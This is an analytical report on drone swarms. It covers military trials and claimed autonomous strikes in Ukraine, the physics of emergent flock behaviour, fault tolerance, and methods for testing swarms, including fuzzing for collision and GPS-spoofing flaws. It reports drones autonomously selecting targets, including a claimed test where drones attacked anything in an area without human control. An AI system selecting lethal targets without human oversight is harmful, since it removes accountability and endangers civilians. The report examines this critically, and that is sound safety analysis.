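Early in 2026, Auterion's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks with live explosives in a coordinated attack in Florida. The company has also flown two groups of 11 drones at once. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, claims that its technology has been used in 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Those drones attacked singly, so the strikes are evidence about autonomous guidance but not about swarms.

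The Florida attack was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 selected entrants. An official told Bloomberg that drones in these trials may find and attack a target autonomously, but that a human commander confirms the choice. In June 2026, some drones that were supposed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, and the commanders refused. The official guessed that the drones were relying on earlier training to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert.

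Drones in a swarm that carry the same flawed software could confirm one another's mistake, like the seven drones with the same camera in the valley. The official also said that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon wanted, and that the Pentagon expected to combine several firms' work.

### Swarms and salvos in Ukraine

The strongest claims of decentralised coordination in combat concern Styx, a system from the company Swarmer. According to *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* (Veselov, 2026), a commentary on the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, an operator sets the mission and target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, change their routes and respond to losses without a separate human command for each decision. Veselov considers this real swarm behaviour but calls current deployments tactical, and mentions groups of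 three, eight or even twenty-five drones.

Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Their total does not separate missions in which several drones coordinated from missions with one. They describe software that helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, given its location, payload and chances of survival, while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Such software could run on the drones, which would make the group decentralised, or in the command centre, which would not.

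Russia's attacks involve far more aircraft, with hundreds of Shahed attack drones mixed with decoys to exhaust the air defences. These attacks are salvos, although news reports often call them swarms, because the drones generally fly assigned routes. Veselov finds no public evidence that the drones negotiate targets or redistribute missions after losses.

It may become harder to tell whether drones or their pilots are making the decisions. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that Russia now uses mesh networks inside long-range attack drones to hit Kyiv precisely. Each radio in a mesh network can pass on messages for the others. Such a network could let drones coordinate, but it could also carry video to a distant pilot and commands back, so its presence alone does not show who is deciding.

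### The test near Bakhmut

The claim that a swarm has already killed people without human direction comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry and head of the drone maker Aero Center. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported his account of a test from two years earlier. He said quadcopters flew to the front and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software was to find and attack anything in a set area.

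Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the test involved ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The later articles add commentary and some detail but do not cite a second witness.

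Even Kokhanovskyy's account of the deaths involves an inference. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a summary of coverage by Ars Technica, piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The company concluded that its drones had killed them, but soldiers also died from other causes on this heavily contested part of the front. Some later articles say "at least two killed", which is more definite than the evidence supports.

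The ten drones probably flew side by side as separate autonomous weapons. None of these accounts describes them exchanging information, and a supplier describing a new weapon would have had good reason to mention it if they did. Nor would they need to exchange information to follow an instruction to attack anything in an area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "there is no connection to the drone at all", but he seems to mean the link to people on the ground, since he goes on to say that nobody could see the video. The drones could have lost that link and still communicated with one another.

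Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, nevertheless calls them a swarm and describes drone swarms as "decentralized by definition". This conflates autonomy with coordination. The article's other example is a single Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. An onboard chip steered it with no link to an operator, so it was autonomous, but it had no other drones to coordinate with. If the ten near Bakhmut were the same sort of weapon, each death would trace back to one drone's software and the people who launched it, with no group decision in between. Proving which drone caused a death would still be difficult, because without a data link there may be no video or operator log to examine.

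### Civilian flights and the research record

Drones have made many parcel deliveries, including tens of thousands for Walmart with the help of Auterion's technology. Deliveries on this scale don't require coordination between drones, because each drone can fly its own assigned route. The Budapest traffic flights are a closer model of coordinated delivery, but they were experiments and carried no parcels.

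Swarm researchers often cite search and farming as motives without flying those missions. Taranta and colleagues open with search and rescue, damage assessment and agriculture, then describe a military system. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) also mention search and rescue in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, and the US Department of Agriculture provided some of their funding, but their trial tested collision avoidance.

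One small trial is unusually well documented. Eight identical quadcopters flew together outdoors six times, and the project logged 140 individual flights in all. Each drone repeatedly calculated its reachable set, all the positions it could occupy over the next four seconds, and broadcast it directly to the others. When a drone detected an overlap with a neighbour's set, it took avoiding action, and no drones collided. Phillips and colleagues had found a centralised version too unreliable with the radios that such small aircraft can carry, so decentralisation was a practical necessity. A separate long-range radio connected each drone to ground control for safety.

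Flights like this are rare in the literature. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers that proposed new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only 8 per cent (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent (about three papers) flew more than three drones outdoors.

The count covers papers tagged "multi-robot" or "swarm" from five years of four engineering conferences. It leaves out military and company trials and work published only in journals, and it includes papers on ground robots. Still, the gap is too wide for those choices to explain. Most proposed methods for controlling a swarm have never been tested in wind, with poor GPS and lost messages, all at once.

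### How much of this is decentralised?

Whether these drones were decentralised depends on which decision is considered. Published data support the view that movement was decentralised in the Budapest flights and among the eight quadcopters of Phillips and colleagues. The largest of these flights involved 100 drones. CCAST's drones also planned their own routes, but relied on a central program for information about each other. The Shahed salvos, and probably the ten drones near Bakhmut, do not count as swarms, since nothing shows that the drones coordinated at all.

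Decentralised choice of tasks is much rarer. Heron's auction is the clearest documented case. Styx may be another, in groups of up to about 25, and Perdix left the drones to decide how to carry out a play. In the other systems, as far as the evidence shows, a person or a central program assigned the work. Decentralised choice of targets is rarer still. Auterion's operator picked targets by hand, and Swarm Forge's commanders could refuse them.

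For most of what is now called a "swarm", an investigator asking why a drone was in a particular place can therefore start with an order or assignment that somebody could have recorded. The exchanges between drones mainly help explain its final movements, such as why it turned left around a neighbouring drone and hit something else.

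## How can a swarm do something no drone was told to do?

An investigator can often explain why one drone turned left by reading its program and the messages it received. The behaviour of the whole group can be harder to explain, because it may depend on how many drones are flying, how close together they are, how late their messages arrive and which parts they have in common. The rule that each drone follows may not include any of these factors.

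### Sudden changes in the whole group

The best-studied example is a stripped-down version of flocking that keeps only the alignment. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that all move at the same speed. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of the particles within a fixed radius, itself included, plus a random error:

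$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle\theta(t)\rangle_r + \Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta \in [-\eta/2,\ \eta/2]$$

The noise $\eta$ sets how large the errors can be. For drones it would stand for gusts and bad readings. The order of the group is

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right|$$

which is near 0 when the $N$ particles head in all directions and near 1 when they all head the same way.

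The group went nowhere until Vicsek and colleagues reduced the noise below a critical value, at which point the particles began to move in a common direction. They put this value at 2.9 for a very large group with 0.4 particles per unit of area, where the unit of length is the radius within which particles align. Complete randomness would be $2\pi$, or about 6.3. At 2.9, a particle can stray up to 83 degrees to either side of its neighbours' average direction.

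Packing the particles more densely has the same effect as lowering the noise. This matters for drones because a flock that bunches up near a boundary becomes denser without anyone changing a setting. *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (Fava, 2024) describes a feedback in which particles in a crowded patch have more neighbours to align with, so the patch can become orderly while everything around it stays disordered. Near the critical value, such patches form dense bands that move through the rest.

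Physicists disagreed for years about whether the order appears gradually or in a jump. Vicsek and colleagues thought it appeared gradually. *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (Grégoire and Chaté, 2004) found a jump and attributed the earlier result to simulations that were too small. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues, 2007) then showed that for typical settings the jump becomes visible only at around 33,000 particles. With about 131,000, the group switched back and forth between order and disorder while the noise stayed constant. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) defended the gradual view using simulations with just as many particles, but moving at low speed. Fava's more recent account supports a jump, though a weak one.

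No drone swarm is anywhere near that size, and in a group of ten any such change is gradual. But the dispute shows that small tests can make an abrupt change look gradual. Chaté and colleagues also found hysteresis. When they slowly raised the noise and then lowered it, the group lost its common direction at one noise level and regained it only at a lower one. If a swarm behaves like this, its current settings do not fully determine its state, so investigators also need to know how it reached that state.

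A more immediate problem is that real drones can behave differently from simulated ones. In Verdoucq and colleagues' simulation, the flock was most erratic with the alignment setting between 0.05 and 0.075, and was fully aligned by 0.1. When they flew ten real drones outdoors, the flock was most erratic between 0.1 and 0.2. A designer who chose 0.1 based on the simulation would have put the real flock at the edge of its least predictable range. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to their simplified model of how a drone flies. They had data from only a few flights, so the exact limits are uncertain.

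### Late messages

Suppose a drone receives a message that its neighbour is four metres higher, so it climbs. The neighbour receives a message that the first drone is four metres lower, so it descends. If the messages arrive late, both drones keep going after they reach the same height, pass each other and have to turn back. When the delay is too long for the strength of the correction, each swing is larger than the last.

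For drones that average a value with their neighbours, Olfati-Saber (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the exact limit. With a fixed two-way network and the same delay $\tau$ on every link, the drones reach agreement only if

$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_n}$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, the matrix that records who hears whom. Take ten drones in a ring, each correcting at a rate of one per second for each neighbour. Then $\lambda_n$ is 4 and the delay must stay below 0.39 seconds. If all ten hear one another, $\lambda_n$ is 10 and the limit drops to 0.16 seconds.

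A longer-range radio can make the swarm unstable. Olfati-Saber describes a formation of vehicles that became unstable when one vehicle received its position relative to one additional vehicle. A designer can compensate by halving the size of each correction, which doubles the tolerable delay but slows agreement.

Real delays are in this range. *FDA Flocking* (Jond and Saska, 2026) takes 0.4 seconds as typical for multirotor swarms. In its simulation of ten drones, an ordinary flocking rule did not reliably align the group under that delay and realistic noise. A version in which each drone predicted its neighbours' velocities one second ahead did much better.

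In *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013), Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated drones hovering around a target and found that delay could set off "dangerous oscillations". Stronger velocity matching damped them. Nine real quadcopters then flew for 20 minutes with only minor, short-lived oscillations near the virtual walls. However, extremely strong matching could leave simulated drones that started from rest stuck in place.

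Real drones can swing back and forth for reasons other than delay. In *Decentralised, Self-Organising Drone Swarms using Coupled Oscillators* (2025), simulated drones starting in a cross rearranged themselves into a pentagon. In the test with real drones, the four outer drones moved back and forth around the central one, and the cross never became a pentagon. Smoothing improved the results, which suggests that jittery signals were at least part of the cause.

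### Errors that look like agreement

Engineers often expect a swarm to be robust because it has no central part whose failure would stop everything. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) write in *Safety in Numbers* that a completely distributed system has no common-mode failure point. Such a system has no central computer to fail, but drones of the same make can still fail together because they share camera models, software and satellite signals. Winfield and Nembrini analyse only random faults and treat design errors as a separate problem.

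The quorum in the valley shows how much difference a shared weakness makes. Suppose an aircraft is in the next sector and each of the ten cameras has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If the cameras err independently, the chance that six or more miss it is about 1 in 6,800. Now suppose that the seven cameras of the same model miss it only in glare, which is present 10 per cent of the time and blinds all seven. The swarm now enters the occupied sector one time in ten, almost 700 times as often, but testing the drones one at a time would give the same 10 per cent miss rate in both cases.

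A flock can also appear to fly normally when all its drones share the same error. Virágh and colleagues' quadcopters all got their positions from GPS. If interference shifted every reading by 30 metres in the same direction, the calculated distances between the drones would still be correct, because the error cancels when a drone subtracts one position from another. The flock could then keep its spacing while flying 30 metres past a virtual wall, and comparing the drones' readings would not reveal the mistake.

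### One broken robot holding back the rest

Winfield and Nembrini asked how the failure of each part of a robot would affect the group. They expected motor failure to be serious, because a robot that cannot move but still communicates would hold the others in place. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured this effect in a later version of the swarm, using ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks.

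The robots had to travel together towards an infrared beacon. Each one moved away from robots that came too close, and turned towards the centre of the group after 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything. Its beacon sensor could detect whether the beacon was visible but not where it was. Robots that could see the beacon kept a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked by others. This difference moved the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. A single robot could not find the beacon this way, and in the trials the behaviour needed at least five robots.

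Bjerknes and Winfield then deliberately made robots fail and timed how long the other robots took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that caused no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
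| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |

A dead robot was just an obstacle. The group took 59 seconds longer with one, but that is small compared with the variation between runs, so the dead robot may hardly have slowed the group. A robot with failed motors kept sending its infrared signal, and the others kept turning back towards it, so the rule that kept the group together also stopped it from moving on. Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with the broken ones, as many as three of them in the six runs that succeeded with two motor failures.

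### Why adding robots can make a swarm less reliable

Spare robots ought to make a swarm more dependable, and Bjerknes and Winfield began with a standard formula that supports this. If $M$ is a robot's mean time between failures, its chance of still working after time $t$ is $e^{-t/M}$. If robots fail independently, the chance that at least $k$ out of $N$ are still working is

$$P(k,N,t)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\left(e^{-t/M}\right)^i\left(1-e^{-t/M}\right)^{N-i}$$

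They took $M$ to be eight hours, based on a study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. For a swarm of ten robots that needs five to work, the formula gives a probability of about 99.5 per cent that at least five still work after 100 minutes, and 71 per cent after five hours. If five were always enough, each additional robot would raise that probability.

But a larger swarm also takes longer to get away from a broken member. In this experiment's algorithm, the group's speed falls with the square root of its size, $v = C/\sqrt N$, while its diameter grows with the square root, $d = D\sqrt N$. On average the group has to travel half its diameter to leave a broken robot behind, so the time it needs is

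$$t_s=\frac{d}{2v}=\frac{D}{2C}\,N$$

Ten robots took 879 seconds with one motor failure, or 87.9 seconds per robot. Bjerknes and Winfield also assumed that a swarm can free itself only if no more than a tenth of its robots have failed, because the ten robots always coped with one motor failure but not with two. This sets $k$ at $0.9N$.

Doubling the swarm therefore doubles the number of robots that can fail and also doubles the time in which they can do so. The expected number of failures roughly quadruples, while the number the swarm can tolerate only doubles. Putting the values into the formula gives:

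| Robots | Time to get clear | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17.3 | 8 | below 0.01 |

More reliable robots allow a swarm to grow larger before it has this problem. If the robots' mean time between failures rises from eight hours to 24, a swarm of 70 is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 was before.

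The model assumes that robots fail independently and at a constant rate, that the group stays circular, and that every failure is the worst kind, in which only the motors fail. The one-tenth limit and the 87.9 seconds come from trials with ten robots. Bjerknes and Winfield admit that the limit may not hold for larger swarms, but argue that one counterexample is enough to discredit the claim that swarms are robust by default.

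The figure of 0.5 at 40 robots does not apply to aircraft. A flock 200 metres wide that flies at 4 m/s needs about 25 seconds to cover half its width, and hardly any other drones will fail in that time. Designers can also give the flock a fixed cruising speed, so that it does not slow down as it grows. The time to get clear would then grow only with the square root of $N$, and the expected failures with $N^{1.5}$. Expected failures would still grow faster than the number the flock can tolerate, so adding drones would eventually make it less reliable, but only at a much larger size. The assumption that drones fail independently is the least safe one to carry over, for the reason the seven cameras illustrate.

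The anchoring could happen in the air. A quadcopter that loses a motor usually comes down, but one whose navigation fails while its radio still works could hover in place, like the e-puck with dead motors. In a flock with long-range attraction, the hovering drone's neighbours would keep turning back to it. The 2018 Budapest rule has no such attraction, but its alignment term would still slow any drone that passed close by.

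The finding that carries over best is that a partly failed member can do more harm than one that has failed completely. In the valley, a drone that has lost power sends no "clear" report, which makes the swarm more cautious, while a drone with a blinded camera and a working radio adds a false "clear" report to the count.

### Catching faults early

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that robots need to detect and deal with faulty neighbours, rather like an immune system. They cite an earlier algorithm by Christensen and colleagues, modelled on the synchronised flashing of fireflies, that lets working robots find and remove failed ones. A robot that has only partly failed is harder to recognise because it still shows some signs of working.

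Much of the later work also deals with faults only after a robot has failed. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, points out that many real faults build up slowly, as dirt collects on a motor or a sensor, and tests ways to act before the robot fails. In simulations, groups of 5, 10 or 20 wheeled robots collected items and returned them to a base while their motors and sensors wore out at random rates. In one version, a robot that showed signs of wear drove back to base for repair or replacement. In the other, it shut down where it stood and a new robot set out from the base.

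Returning early was usually as good or better. Robots that had shut down became obstacles, and others spent longer near them while steering around them, so they were more likely to break down there too. In narrow corridors, they could block the way completely. It was typically best to turn back when a part still had 60 to 80 per cent of its original condition.

With O'Keeffe's fault detector, groups of 10 or 20 robots that returned early collected between 65 and 950 per cent more than groups that shut down. This comparison overstates the advantage of returning, because the detector raises the alarm early, which helps robots that return but makes the others shut down while they could still work. Compared with shutting down at the ideal moment, returning early ranged from 3 per cent worse to 50 per cent better. It worked badly in groups of five robots that relied on one another to work out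 their positions, because too few were left to maintain the network.

The detector looks for a robot that behaves differently from the others, so it is poorly suited to finding errors that many robots share. In the valley, the seven drones with blinded cameras would form the normal pattern, and the three with working cameras would appear abnormal.

### When two swarms meet

A swarm that works as intended on its own can also fail when it meets another swarm. Suppose two firms each program their drones to climb ten metres when an aircraft from outside the swarm approaches at the same height. When the two swarms meet, both climb, are level again, and climb again, until they reach their height limits. Neither firm programmed its drones to go to the limit, and neither would see this happen by testing only its own swarm.

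There is little direct evidence from flights. Verdoucq and colleagues came closest when they flew a single intruder drone at their flock of ten. The flock turned away together, spread out and recovered its alignment within seconds. In simulation, though, the flock's drones needed an alignment setting of about 0.3 to stay fully aligned with each other when an intruder was present, three times the value that was enough without one. A second swarm would be a harder test, because it would also be reacting to the first.

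Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021), in *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, simulated about two million particles with a variant of the Vicsek rule and put one small obstacle in their path. Particles behind the obstacle sometimes formed a dense clump heading the wrong way, and others joined it until the whole flock had reversed. Placing a small, dense group in the flock, facing the other way, could also reverse it, unless the noise was low.

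These particles have no size and only align, so the result is at most a hint about how aircraft would behave. It would matter most if drones from two swarms treated one another as neighbours. If two operators bought the same software, with the same message format, their swarms could in effect become one.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

A behaviour is unforeseen if none of the people involved predicted it, and unforeseeable if they could not have predicted it even with reasonable effort and the best knowledge and methods of the time. After an accident, someone is likely to call the behaviour unforeseeable, though the evidence often shows only that it was unforeseen. Winfield and Nembrini note that there is no formal method for listing a system's hazards, so engineers have to brainstorm. They may therefore miss a hazard that they could easily have foreseen.

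As methods improve, designers can also foresee more. Once Olfati-Saber's limit was available, a designer who knew the delay and the network could calculate whether an averaging rule would oscillate. The jump in the Vicsek model is a better candidate for unforeseeable behaviour, at least for a while, because anyone who relied on the 1995 simulations had good reason to expect a gradual change.

In many cases, people foresee the type of behaviour but not its details. Winfield and Nembrini predicted that a robot with failed motors would anchor the swarm, and suspected that the others could sometimes pull free. They did not know that pulling free would take 15 minutes, or that two such failures would stop the swarm from reaching the beacon in four runs out of ten.

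The helicopter accident is also of this kind, with the added difficulty that the relevant knowledge was split among three parties. The camera maker could know that the model fails in low sun, the integrator that seven drones carried it, and the rule designer that six reports were enough to cross. Any of them could have predicted the type of failure by asking the other two. Nobody could have predicted the exact minute or the helicopter's sector. Almost any accident becomes unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail, so a claim that nobody could have foreseen one means little until it is clear how detailed the prediction had to be.

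## How can a swarm's behaviour be tested before use?

Testing the valley swarm late in the day with an aircraft parked in the next sector would have made the fault obvious, because all ten drones would have crossed. Testers can find a failure this way without predicting it, but they have to choose conditions in which it can happen and agree beforehand on what counts as a failure of the group.

### What to require of the group

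Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues point out in *AERoS* (2023) that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots deal with each robot separately and set no limits for a swarm. They propose a six-stage process, adapted from guidance on machine learning, and illustrate it with a swarm of wheeled robots that store and fetch coats at public events.

First, the engineers describe the robots, the surroundings and the job, and list hazards for the whole swarm, such as a blocked exit route. Second, they turn the hazards into measurable limits. Third, they decide which conditions and faults to test, how often, and what to measure. Fourth, they write the local rule and try it out. Fifth, they verify the resulting group behaviour against the limits. Finally, they load the rule onto the real robots, test them in a controlled space where someone can shut down the whole swarm, and log the differences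 they expect between the tests and everyday use. Each stage adds to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The limits for the cloakroom include these:

| Condition | Limit for the swarm |
|---|---|
| No faults | Fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 m/s |
| No faults | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery site at any time (stationary means not moving for over 10 seconds) |
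| 10% of robots cut off from all communication | Less than 0.1% more high-speed collisions over a day, and less than 10% more stationary robots |
| Half the wheel motors failed on 50% of robots | The same two limits |

The limits under faults are the most useful part, because they require the group to stay safe even when some of its members fail. An equivalent limit for the valley would forbid the swarm from entering an occupied sector even when every camera of one model fails at once. A quorum of six could not have met that limit, because the swarm carried seven cameras of the same model.

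Some of the cloakroom limits are hard to test in practice. If the robots have less than one high-speed collision a day, a 0.1 per cent increase is less than one extra collision in a thousand days. Testers would need to record millions of collisions to distinguish that increase from chance. Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the limits and tested nearly all of them in simulation, but they had not yet taken a swarm through all six stages.

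### Checking one method against another

Simulations cost little to run, so testers can repeat them thousands of times, but the results depend on what the programmer included in the simulation. Laboratory trials use real motors and sensors in controlled surroundings. Field trials add weather, radio interference and passers-by, but they cost so much that testers seldom run many.

Much of the same team later compared several methods on one task. For *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), five robots searched a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers and took them to one side. The robots had to stay out of a red zone in front of a fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed to enter an amber strip around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that used the real robots' code, and five with the robots themselves. Each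 trial lasted 200 seconds. They also fed the simulated data into a model checker, a program that works through every state a mathematical model can reach.

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule under every method. That is hardly surprising, since the robots wandered at random and had no means of recognising the exit. The researchers suggest putting a radio beacon there. The methods disagreed about how badly the swarm broke the rule:

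| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the model built from the simple simulator's data, a robot was in the red zone at only 14 of 200 time steps. The swarm did worse as the tests became more realistic. Some of the difference may be chance, given how few detailed and physical trials there were, and the tracking cameras lost sight of robots for 10 to 21 per cent of the time. Even so, a developer who had allowed up to 60 seconds in the red zone would have passed the swarm in simulation and failed it in the laboratory.

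Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when one depends on the other. The model checker used data from the simulators, so it could not reveal that both were too optimistic. It did help the team notice that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding one another than working, so a group might move constantly and get nothing done.

All of these trials took place in the laboratory. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 engineering papers and found that field trials of drone swarms are also rare.

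### Searching for failures

In the valley, a tester could have tried every combination of camera faults. Each of the ten cameras either works or is blinded, which makes 1,024 combinations, and the swarm crosses in 386 of them when an aircraft is in the next sector. A computer could test all 1,024 in under a second. But positions, wind and message delays vary continuously, so nobody can try every combination of those, and random trials may miss the rare ones that cause trouble. Testers can instead have a program search for these rare combinations.

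In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) evolved obstacle courses for ten simulated robots that followed flocking rules. Each course had six obstacles, described by their position, size and angle. The program scored each course from 0, if the flock crossed it perfectly, to 1, if the flock failed completely, then combined and altered the highest-scoring courses. The researchers sorted failures into 20 types by the relative speed and direction of the two parts into which the flock split. In 8,000 simulated runs for each method, the evolved courses produced 17 types and random courses produced nine, all of which were among the 17. The researchers ignored collisions because they assumed these would not damage the robots, but a search for drone failures would have to count them.

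Another way to search is fuzz testing, in which a program keeps altering the inputs to software until something goes wrong. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues used extra drones as the input. An extra drone could push against a member of the swarm, chase it, fly between two members or herd the group, but it was not allowed to ram anything. A test counted as a failure if a member hit an obstacle or another member, or if the mission took more than about twice its usual time.

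To choose the next test, the program reran each flight with one drone or obstacle removed at a time and measured how much the other drones' paths changed. If this pattern of influences was new, the program ran a similar test next. Otherwise, it ran a very different one. Ordinary fuzzers select tests that run new lines of code, but drones run nearly all their code within a few tests, however they fly.

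Jung and colleagues tested four published swarm algorithms, with 4 to 15 drones, for 24 hours each. They found 42 logic flaws, all of which the developers acknowledged. In one algorithm, the pull towards the group was so strong for a distant drone that it flew into a wall. Another algorithm, which assigned tasks by bidding, could give a task to a drone that had already crashed, and the swarm would then wait indefinitely.

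Repairing one flaw could expose another. Capping the pull towards the group stopped drones from hitting the wall, but the swarm then often got stuck, so the researchers also had to make the leader wait for stragglers. Two other repairs that worked separately failed when combined, until the researchers adjusted the repairs' settings by hand. A developer who changes one line of a swarm's program therefore needs to repeat the group tests as well as the test for that line.

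These were research programs, and commercial software may be better or worse. But a developer who could have found a flaw with a day of automated testing would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Later tools search for other causes of failure. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* describes a program that revealed five design flaws by feeding false data to robots running either of two collision-avoidance algorithms. A single false reading could cause a collision. The two fuzzers in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) look for cases where a false GPS signal indirectly makes drones collide. The better fuzzer succeeded 60 per cent of the time with one control algorithm and 87 per cent with another.

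AI agents now do some of this work. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), agents proposed and tested 428 possible logic flaws in the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. People checked the results and confirmed that 105 of the flaws were real and previously unknown. Eight of these involved safeguards that did not apply properly, including limits on where a drone may fly. The flaws are in the autopilots of individual drones, but every drone in a swarm may share them.

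### Searching for behaviours nobody asked for

Unlike all these programs, novelty search needs no definition of failure, because it looks for group behaviour that differs from anything it has already produced. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) introduced it to swarm robotics as a way to find useful rules. The method can also help a safety engineer find what else a group of robots might do.

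Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, searched over rules for eight small wheeled robots. Each rule was just four numbers: a speed and a turning rate for when a robot detects another ahead, and a second pair for when it does not. A neural network condensed a video of each simulated run into a list of numbers, $b$. The program then compared $b$ with the $k$ most similar behaviours it had stored, $B_1$ to $B_k$:

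$$\text{Novelty}(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(b, B_i)$$

The search ran for 100 generations of 50 rules each, keeping and altering the most novel rules each time. It found rules that made the robots spread out, cluster or follow one another in a circle.

The behaviours a search finds depend on how it measures them. When Mattson and colleagues replaced the neural network with five hand-picked measures, such as average speed, the search never returned a group that spread out, because those measures often failed to distinguish spreading out from random movement. People can also notice differences that a program misses. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023), a search that showed a person the three most novel behaviours in each generation found 91 per cent more behaviours than the best automatic search.

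### What simulators leave out

Mattson and colleagues then ran the rules on real robots. They had adjusted their simulator to match measurements of the robots' friction and sensing, and 70 per cent of the group behaviours it produced appeared in the real robots on the first attempt. With an almost unadjusted simulator, the figure was 22 per cent. That simulator also produced two behaviours that the real robots could not perform. In one, the robots slid along the walls, which was possible only because the simulated walls had no friction.

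A false alarm like this wastes time. Behaviour that real robots show but the simulator never produces is more dangerous. The experiment could not reveal such cases because the researchers tried only rules whose behaviour they had already seen in simulation. Vega and colleagues found one by accident when a faulty robot in their circling swarm of real robots kept failing to detect the robot ahead and moved inwards, which broke up the circle. They went back to the simulator only afterwards and gave one robot a different rule from the others.

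Programmers often leave out of simulators the faults that matter most to a group. In the simple simulator for the fire-exit study, robots recognised every object correctly. A valley simulator with the same assumption might never produce a false "clear" report. The gusts, GPS errors and lost messages of outdoor flight are also hard to simulate. A simplified model of how a drone flies can mislead a designer too, as happened with the flights near Bordeaux.

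### How many hours without a failure are enough?

Suppose a swarm has a constant failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Its chance of flying $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Testers can work out the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a swarm flies for 300 hours without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 hours. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in ten million hours, they need thirty million hours without a failure, which is about 3,400 years for one swarm flying day and night. A hundred identical swarms flying at the same time would still need 34 years. If one of them failed during the test, the total required would rise to about 47 million hours.

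The whole swarm has to fly together during the test hours. Ten drones flying for an hour provide ten hours of evidence about their motors, but only one hour of evidence about the decisions they make as a group.

Regulators use the same arithmetic for modest targets. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, sets 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free hours for the first four of its risk levels. The European regulator EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also sets 3,000 hours for the third level. Even 30,000 failure-free hours can only show that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000 hours.

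In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Removing bugs during testing does not solve the problem, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. For one program, they extrapolated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

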